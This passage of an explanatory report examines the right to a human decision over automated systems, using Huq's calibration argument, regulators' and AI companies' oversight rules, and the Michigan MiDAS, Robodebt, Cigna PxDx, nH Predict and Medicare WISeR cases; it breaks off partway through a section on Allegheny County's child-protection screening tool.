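Article 22 gives people the same protection from machine-only decisions however accurate the machine is. That makes sense only if a human decision has some value apart from its accuracy, or if people can be relied on to decide better than machines.

Supporters of a right to a human decision offer reasons of both kinds. A person may notice that a case differs from those the designers had in mind, such as an applicant who missed payments only during a month in hospital. A named official can answer questions and take the blame. An applicant refused by one bank's clerk may do better at another bank, but probably not if both banks use the same model. Many people also want the decision-maker to hear them out, which matters most in court.

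Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to have a human decide in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible justifications: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not individualized enough, and that they harm others. He finds that none justifies a general right. People also make mistakes and discriminate, and their real reasons can be as hard to inspect as a model's workings. Huq would set the limits of machine decisions according to what prediction tools can technically do. Within those limits, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

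In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about 20% of the borrowers it rates at a 20% risk of default do default. Huq uses the idea more broadly, to address due process, privacy and discrimination as well. The narrow meaning still helps test what such a right would give an individual.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 100 would default. A model rates 200 of the applicants at a 35% risk of default and the other 800 at 3.75%. Both ratings are exactly right on average, since 70 people in the first group and 30 in the second would default. If the bank refuses everyone in the first group, it turns away 130 people who would have repaid. A right to calibration alone would not help them, because the model is already perfectly calibrated.

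A human reviewer doesn't automatically help the refused applicants either. If she approves 40 of the 200 at random, on average 26 will repay and 14 will default. To do better, she needs information the model didn't have, such as that a debt on the file belongs to the applicant's former husband. The argument for a human decision is therefore much stronger when the reviewer can gather new evidence than when she has only the data the model used.

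Calibration is also hard to verify. The bank can compare the 3.75% with what its borrowers do, but it cannot learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them. A customer cannot show from her own file that a model is badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of many results. Someone with access to the records would have to check it for her, and SCHUFA would not even tell OQ which factors it used.

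Her case nevertheless supports Huq's argument in one respect. OQ wanted to know what had gone into her score and to remove the errors she believed it contained. A more attentive bank employee could not have explained a score whose calculation SCHUFA kept secret. The GDPR's preamble partly addresses this problem by saying that organisations should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, which is close to what Huq proposes.

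His proposal works best for decisions like loans, where later events show whether the prediction was right, at least for applicants who were approved. For these decisions, a tested model, a right to correct the data and a person who will consider new evidence probably protect applicants better than a clerk who signs every refusal. The law can also hold a bank liable for its model's mistakes, so responsibility does not require a human decision in each case. The proposal is weaker for judgments with no agreed right answer, such as whether a home is safe enough for a child, because people would first have to agree on which later events would show that a judgment was wrong.

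### What regulators and AI companies ask for

Data protection authorities have mostly tried to make human involvement real. At its 2025 meeting in Seoul, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of these authorities, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI. Under the resolution, having a person present is not enough. The reviewer needs a clear role, suitable knowledge, enough time and resources, and real power to change the outcome, and the organisation should evaluate whether the oversight works. The call for evaluation is the most useful part because it concerns results. The resolution is not binding, but the Assembly's members enforce binding data protection laws.

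AI companies also set conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, law enforcement, migration and essential government services, a longer list than Colorado's. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review output before it is finalised in areas such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, and requires customers to disclose that they used AI. Both Anthropic requirements apply only when the output reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

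Anthropic's rule clearly requires approval before a decision takes effect. OpenAI's rule requires "human review" but doesn't specify when, so a customer might argue that a review after a refusal is enough. Both rules are conditions in a contract between the AI company and its customer. A tenant wrongly refused by a landlord's chatbot is not a party to that contract, so it gives the tenant no right to a review. The AI company can cut off the landlord's access, but only if it learns of the violation, and the landlord can switch to an open model running on the landlord's own computers.

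### Eight decisions under three laws

The table assumes that a machine makes each decision alone and that the decision takes effect before anyone reviews it. "GDPR" means Article 22, and the Colorado column refers to the act that applies from January 2027.

| Decision | GDPR | UK Act of 2025 | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film | No. The effect is too slight. | No, for the same reason. | No. The act excludes product recommendations. |
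| Refusing a loan | Yes. Barred unless an exception applies, most likely the one for contracts. | Yes. Allowed with safeguards. | Yes. Lending is on the list. |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Yes. Barred unless an exception applies. | Yes. Allowed with safeguards. | Yes. Employment is on the list. |
| Stopping a benefit | Yes. It has a legal effect, and the agency would normally need a law that authorises it. | Yes. Allowed with safeguards. | Unclear. Benefits are on the list, but the duties fall on businesses and the act excludes fraud prevention. |
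| Issuing or refusing a prescription | Yes, if it significantly affects the patient. Stricter conditions apply to health data. | Yes, on the same test, with stricter conditions for health data. | Usually no. Most health-care providers are exempt. |
| Refusing bail | No. A separate EU directive covers criminal justice and has its own limits on machine-only decisions. | Yes, but under separate rules for law enforcement. | No. Liberty is not on the list. |
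| Sending a child protection worker to a family | Probably. An investigation intrudes on family life, though a court might not find every visit significant enough. | Probably, on the same test. | Probably not. A visit that the family did not ask for is hardly access to a service. |
| Ordering a military strike | No. National defence is outside the GDPR. | No, in practice. Defence has a broad exemption. | No. War is not on the list. |

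Several answers change if a person makes the final decision using the machine's score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the loan score still falls under Article 22 as long as the bank draws strongly on it. The ruling came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. A lender whose staff are meaningfully involved is therefore probably outside the UK rules. Colorado's act still applies if the score materially influenced the refusal.

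The ruling is harder to apply to child protection visits. A social worker usually chooses which families to visit, with or without a score. The CJEU considered a score that one company sends to another for a decision about a contract, whereas a child protection agency may calculate its own score and has no contract with the family. A court could extend the reasoning to an agency whose staff almost always follow the score, but the ruling doesn't require this.

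## Benefit fraud and debt notices in Michigan and Australia

Many of the rights described so far help only people who object. In the 2010s, two government agencies relied on objections to correct the mistakes of their automated systems. Michigan's MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud, and Australia's Robodebt billed people for benefits they had supposedly been overpaid. Both systems used fixed rules rather than learned models, so their errors are little evidence of how accurately a current AI model would judge the same files. They are more useful for showing what can happen when an agency lets decisions stand unless someone complains, which it could do with any kind of system.

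### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

Michigan had good reason to want better checks. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that mistakes and fraud had cost the state an estimated $260 million. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013.

A federal judge later called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency wrote them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the process:

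1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a benefit claim.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply online, or 14 on paper.
3. If she missed the deadline, the rules treated her as having knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she said she had not lied on purpose.
4. MiDAS sent her notices of the finding and a bill for the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. She had 30 days to appeal.
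5. If she neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to establish it. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the state Auditor General's finding that the questionnaire asked only whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why she thought she was entitled to benefits. A claimant who answered no to the first question but ticked a box saying she needed the money could be guilty of fraud under the rules.

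Of the 60 fraud findings the auditors examined, 46 concerned people who had not replied to the agency. The agency had not told these people that it would treat silence as fraud. The auditors still accepted that its attempts to reach them met the official requirements.

Many people had no reason to expect a questionnaire, because MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years. Claimants alleged that some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts and that the system failed to send others, according to an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and, because she had not answered it, found a year later that she had committed fraud. It billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the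 agency's emails, since she was no longer claiming anything.

Replying to the questionnaire did not always help. According to a court ruling published by FindLaw, Grant Bauserman and his former employer both answered it and denied that he had been working there, but the system still accused him.

A federal appeals court viewed the procedure more favorably in 2023. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges noted that the agency had sent all four remaining claimants notices with 30 days to protest, and had taken their money only months or years later. None of them had lost a benefit they were receiving. The court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because no earlier case had clearly made such forms unlawful, and it left open whether the forms were constitutional. Michigan did formally give people a chance to object before it took anything, but that was little help to someone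 who had moved house.

### What the state found when it checked

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. It then reviewed the old cases. In December 2016, FOX 17 (2016) reported the best-known result, that the agency had overturned 93% of the 22,427 findings in the first batch. In *Automated Stategraft*, Rachael Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, applies that rate to more than 60,000 findings, but the final figures were lower.

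*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed.

Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. In most of these cases the person had been overpaid but had not meant to defraud anyone. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake might have to repay $1,000, but with the full penalty for fraud they owed $5,000.

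The error rate was 85% without a human involved and 44% with one, but this difference doesn't show that adding a human reduced errors. The cases were not assigned at random, and investigators may have received the ones with stronger evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) adds that the investigators' cases also involved contact with the claimant. Any improvement could therefore have come from what claimants told the staff, rather than from better judgment about the same file.

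The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so its figures leave out anyone an investigator had cleared. It is therefore impossible to work out what share of the wrong accusations investigators caught. Suppose that 1,000 accusations reached them and 850 were wrong, the same share as in the computer-only group. If they upheld all 150 correct accusations, they must have cleared about 732 innocent people, or 86% of those wrongly accused, for the final error rate to be 44%. But if only 44% of the accusations that reached them were wrong, investigators who cleared nobody would have produced the same final error rate.

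The court record gives some reason to suspect that staff often made little difference, because they could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the machine. An employee who has to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud cannot correct the errors that rule causes. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step, but she still received a fraud finding after failing to answer a questionnaire. The agency had sent it to an address where she said she no longer lived. She won a late appeal in 2017.

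Michigan had considered a better arrangement, suggested by CSG, a consulting company on the project, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Even under this plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

### Income averaging in Australia

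Robodebt started in 2015 as a budget measure. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department often had only an annual total from the tax office. It divided the total evenly across the year, a method called income averaging. It then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported while on benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains.

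Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. While on benefits, she truthfully reports that she earns nothing. The department divides her annual income of $26,000 by 26 fortnights, gets $1,000, and concludes that she hid that amount in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

If a simplified benefit paid $600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, an income of $1,000 would have entitled her to only $175. The department would therefore claim back $425 for each fortnight, or $5,525 in total, although she owes nothing.

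Suppose that a man really did earn $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming for the same 13 fortnights. His annual income and his reports to the department would be identical to hers. An official could not tell the two apart from those numbers and would need their payslips.

Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. It was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. (All Australian sums are in Australian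 dollars.)

Michigan used a similar shortcut. Its agency decided that Khadija Cole had earned $733.45 every week for 13 weeks. She argued in court that it had spread her income evenly across the period. But while she was bankrupt, she had also signed a settlement admitting fraud.

### The burden of proof and the repeated error

In both schemes, the agency used incomplete records to infer that people owed it money and left them to disprove it, when it would normally have had to show that they owed the money. An Australian might need payslips from several years earlier, possibly from an employer that no longer existed. In Michigan, the accused often did not know what they had to disprove, because the findings included no facts or reasons. Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray complained in a 2015 memo, which Gerdes reprints, that claimants learned the details only at an appeal hearing.

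This shifts work from the agency to someone who may have no lawyer and little money. It also makes the accuracy of decisions depend on how many letters reach the right address. Only 4,955 of the Michigan cases were settled on appeal, while nobody appealed in 62,784.

The same rules also applied to every file, so their errors spread quickly. Michigan opened more than five times the usual number of fraud cases in 2014, according to Shaefer and Gray, even though new unemployment claims were at a forty-year low. The share of overpayments the agency attributed to fraud rose from about 10% to over a third. Kohl adds that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Anyone who compared these totals with the previous year's could have seen that something had changed.

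In Australia, individual reviewers did find the error. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous tribunal decisions struck down income averaging while the scheme was running. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was also heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme until November 2019. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt while the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Reviewers might have caught nearly all the wrong debts in the cases they heard and still have left almost all of the scheme's wrong debts in place. To prevent this, an agency would have to stop using a rule that reviewers repeatedly reject, or at least reopen similar cases.

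### Inquiries, settlements and reforms

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), so outside oversight had not worked well either. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

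In June 2026 a court approved the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The robodebt scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is well above the total of the unlawful debts. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people stand to receive compensation. In September Parliament exempted the payments from tax and income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, compensation for a false debt could have reduced someone's current benefit.

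Michigan's agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle Bauserman's class action, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people are sharing that money. Michigan has cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment and banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified. But Kohl reports that the agency still treated findings as final if they weren't appealed in time, and kept taking money from people's wages to collect the debts.

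### Bad rules and late reviews

Both governments were trying to solve a real problem. Michigan's review upheld about 18,700 fraud findings, and many of the people it cleared of fraud had still been overpaid. State officials credited MiDAS with saving money and streamlining the process, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). Checks are still needed, since a later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan. A computer is well suited to detecting that a claimant has died, because deaths are recorded, but it is much harder to tell from wage records whether somebody lied.

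Automation can also treat people more equally, since every claimant faces the same rule instead of a strict or lenient examiner. However, income averaging is roughly right for people with steady jobs and badly wrong for people with irregular ones, so most of its errors fall on the second group. The argument from speed is even weaker, because neither government faced an emergency that prevented a person from checking cases first. Cahoo's benefits had ended almost two years before the agency accused her, and Robodebt pursued payments that were several years old.

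The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had taken part. In 72%, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. These errors came from the rule, so an examiner told to average wages would probably have approved them even when reviewing cases before the decision. In another 15%, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the decision. Checking earlier or waiting longer for information might well have prevented those errors.

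Late review made the bad rules far more harmful. Kristen Mendyk said she never received the questionnaires or the findings, which went to an old address. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake, although she too signed a settlement admitting fraud. By the time the agency reconsidered her case in October 2016, it had taken $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. If the agency had been required to speak to her first, it could have heard her explanation before taking any money.

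Supporters of wide use can fairly reply that they would never have approved either system, because they want proof that a machine decides at least as well as people do. Looking for that proof would have taken little work. If Michigan had reopened 50 typical computer-only findings soon after launch, and judged them as it did in 2017, it would have reversed about 42. But the reviewers would have needed permission to question the rule itself. Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

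## Health insurance refusals signed by doctors

In Michigan and Australia, officials mostly looked at a case only after the person objected. Health insurance in the United States should work better, because many states require a company doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. How well this protects patients depends on what the doctor does before signing.

### Cigna's batches of refusals

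In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test because of persistent bone pain. It confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D, but his insurer, Cigna, said the test was not "medically necessary" and refused to pay the $350 bill. The Cigna doctor who signed the refusal letter refused about 60,000 claims in one month, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum.

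Cigna's PxDx system uses a fixed rule to check claims against the company's list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness. If a claim doesn't match, the software marks it for refusal, and company doctors sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

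At that speed, all 300,000 took about 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken over 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx cases. Cigna also said that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving routine screenings with the right diagnosis codes, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. This does make the harm less severe, since the patient gets an unexpected bill but has already had the test.

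Muney also said Cigna wanted it because refusing a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor reading it, could cost a few hundred dollars, which made it cheaper to pay small claims. The expense of the old review was therefore part of what protected patients. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it did so after estimating that it would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

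Many of the mismatched claims may have been for tests that patients didn't need, so this doesn't show that the list was usually wrong. But a doctor who never opens the file can hardly catch the list's mistakes, so the signature added almost nothing to the accuracy of the refusals.

According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members in California sued, arguing that PxDx broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. California has since passed a more specific law, Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and forbids insurers to let software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

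Requiring a licensed doctor would have changed little at Cigna, where doctors already signed the refusals. The duty to consider the patient's history is more useful, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. But this duty, like Colorado's rule against defaulting to the system's output, is hard to enforce from outside, because a refusal letter can look the same whether or not the doctor reviewed the case carefully.

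### What patients allege about nH Predict

UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide government-funded health cover to older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a statistical model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and sets a target date for ending that care (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). In 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in a fall at 91.

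The plaintiffs allege that the model's predictions are unrealistic, that it has a 90% error rate, and that UnitedHealth knew this. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, they also say that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions, and that some patients had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care. The complaint bases the 90% figure on how often patients win when they appeal. This is a poor measure of the model's error rate because few patients appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases.

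Internal documents obtained by the news site STAT showed that managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide.

A 1% target would be hard to reconcile with that description, since 1% of a 20-day prediction is less than five hours. If the target applied to a worker's average instead of each patient, the worker could give one patient an extra week only by cutting a total of one week from other patients' stays. Even if the model is right on average, staff may be unable to help a patient who heals slowly.

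No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that those claims rest on plan documents that said clinicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records showing whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

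The parties are still gathering evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry for proceedings held before Magistrate Judge Shannon G. Elkins* (2026) records that on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs had objected that the company was raising a new defence more than a year late.

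### Medicare's experiment with WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get permission before treating someone. This requirement, called prior authorisation, is common in private plans. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) expanded its use in traditional Medicare in six states through a pilot called WISeR. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

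Software may approve a request, but a human clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The treating doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a reviewer. As with decisions about benefits, checking only the refusals focuses human review on the decisions where mistakes usually do the most harm.

The vendor's decision then binds the contractors who pay Medicare's bills. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors. It also found that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting it.

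The payment terms are the most contentious part. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a vendor earns a share of what Medicare would have spent on the treatment it refuses, and nothing for an approval. Courthouse News reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts the share at up to 20%. The vendor loses the payment if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal, and it pays for processing resubmissions. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccuracy or delay, but records that EFF obtained by suing CMS show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

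### What WISeR has done so far

Patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The gap with other states narrowed after the first three months. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but never did did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), so prior authorisation probably caused the fall. However, the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval at all.

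The researchers also couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may have come from doctors who stopped proposing them. Human review of refusals doesn't help patients whose doctors never proposed the treatment.

In Texas, the vendor initially approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). On those figures, people approved 22 of every 38 requests that the vendor had not initially approved, so they did not simply sign off on its decisions. EFF contrasts the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse. A fairer comparison may be the short list of services for which traditional Medicare already required prior authorisation. Reviewers refused 22.9% of those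 requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

CMS expects an answer within three days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Another request waited 83 days, according to EFF. Hospitals in Washington state said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes.

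CMS also questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix, the Washington vendor, which refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Hanson cautions that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. In Ohio, by contrast, the vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything until it was.

People disagree about how much the AI matters. An engineer told Think Global Health that it differs little from text-analysis software that insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. But according to GAO, the vendors decide, so a patient who asks who refused her injection might get conflicting answers.

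In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The stopgap law that funds the programme expires on 11 December, and opponents may try to end it in the next spending bill.

### Why appeals correct so few refusals

Insurers often point out that patients can appeal. Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered, according to KFF.

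Of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal and the plans reversed about 93. Nobody reconsidered the other 885. We can't assume that 80.7% of those were wrong too, because people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong or when the only problem was a missing document. But some patients with excellent cases don't appeal, because they are too ill or because they pay the bill themselves. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, since the plan may have received new evidence.

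The possibilities are very far apart. The table treats every reversal as the correction of a mistake and every refusal that survived an appeal as right:

| Share of the 885 that were wrong | Wrong refusals left in place | Share of all wrong refusals that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 51% |
| 40% | 354 | 21% |
| 80.7% | 714 | 11.5% |

Appeals alone cannot show which row is closest to the truth. To find out, a regulator could have independent doctors reread a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. With a sample of 400, the regulator could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

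KFF's more recent *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. This figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier figures and only non-urgent requests, so the reversal rate hasn't necessarily fallen.

Appeals are even weaker for small bills. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, according to ProPublica. Even if all of them won, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would stand. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

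### The insurers' case

Automation gives many patients faster answers. The median non-urgent request to a large Medicare Advantage insurer took about a day in 2025, although the rules allowed 14 days, and KFF thinks technology probably explains part of this. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) also lists rapid access to treatment as a potential benefit and wrongful refusals as a risk.

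Insurers are also right that somebody has to question what doctors order. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) criticises WISeR but acknowledges that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage unnecessary ones. An unneeded operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection, and everyone who pays premiums or taxes shares the cost. A human reviewer is not reliably better either, as the second Cigna doctor showed.

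These are good arguments for letting machines approve requests, since speed helps the patient and no doctor needs to spend time on them, but they are weaker for refusals. An insurer could argue that its software refuses more accurately than its doctors do, and a current AI model that reads the whole file might well be more accurate than PxDx's list. But then the insurer should publish the evidence and say that the machine decides. When a doctor signs a refusal in a second, the patient gets neither a tested machine's decision nor a doctor's judgment, but is led to believe that a doctor judged the case.

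### What would make the signature worth something

Reviewers need a workload that leaves them enough time to disagree. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. An insurer that wanted careful review would instead track the share of wrong denials each doctor catches.

The reviewer also needs evidence that the software didn't have. Under PxDx the doctor saw no patient records, so had no basis for overruling the list. A useful review would include the full file and, in doubtful cases, a call to the treating doctor before the refusal goes out. WISeR offers that conversation only when a doctor resubmits a request, after the patient has already waited.

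Incentives are harder to fix. Suppose a vendor earns $200 for each refusal that stands, and that appeals and resubmissions expose one wrong refusal in ten. If the vendor only forfeits the fee when that happens, a wrong refusal still earns it $180 on average, while a correct approval earns nothing. To remove the advantage, CMS would have to add a penalty of at least

*F* × (1 − *d*) / *d*

where *F* is the fee and *d* is the share of wrong refusals that come to light. Here that is $1,800 for each one exposed. The cost of handling resubmissions and the threat of removal from the programme narrow the gap somewhat. A simpler solution is to pay the same for an approval as for a refusal. CMS already pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

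KFF reports that the health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may also make Medicare Advantage plans examine their own decisions more carefully. When one of these plans upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and the plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step, and they reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals in 2025.

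Careful review would cost money. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken doctors 25,000 hours, and the nerve test refusals were expected to save only about $135 each. If a claim is too small to justify five minutes of a doctor's time, the insurer can pay it, as Cigna did before it had PxDx.

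## Child protection screening in Pittsburgh

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, usually spend 30 to 60 minutes on a report about a child and can look up the family's records, whereas Cigna's doctors signed refusals in about a second without opening the file. Since August 2016, the call workers have also had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A software fault once gave them some wrong scores, and their response is some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes.

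### How the score works

When someone reports a concern about a child, the call worker and a supervisor decide whether the county should investigate. A wrong decision can leave a child with someone who hurts them, or put a family that did nothing wrong through an investigation. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so the score matters only for the others.

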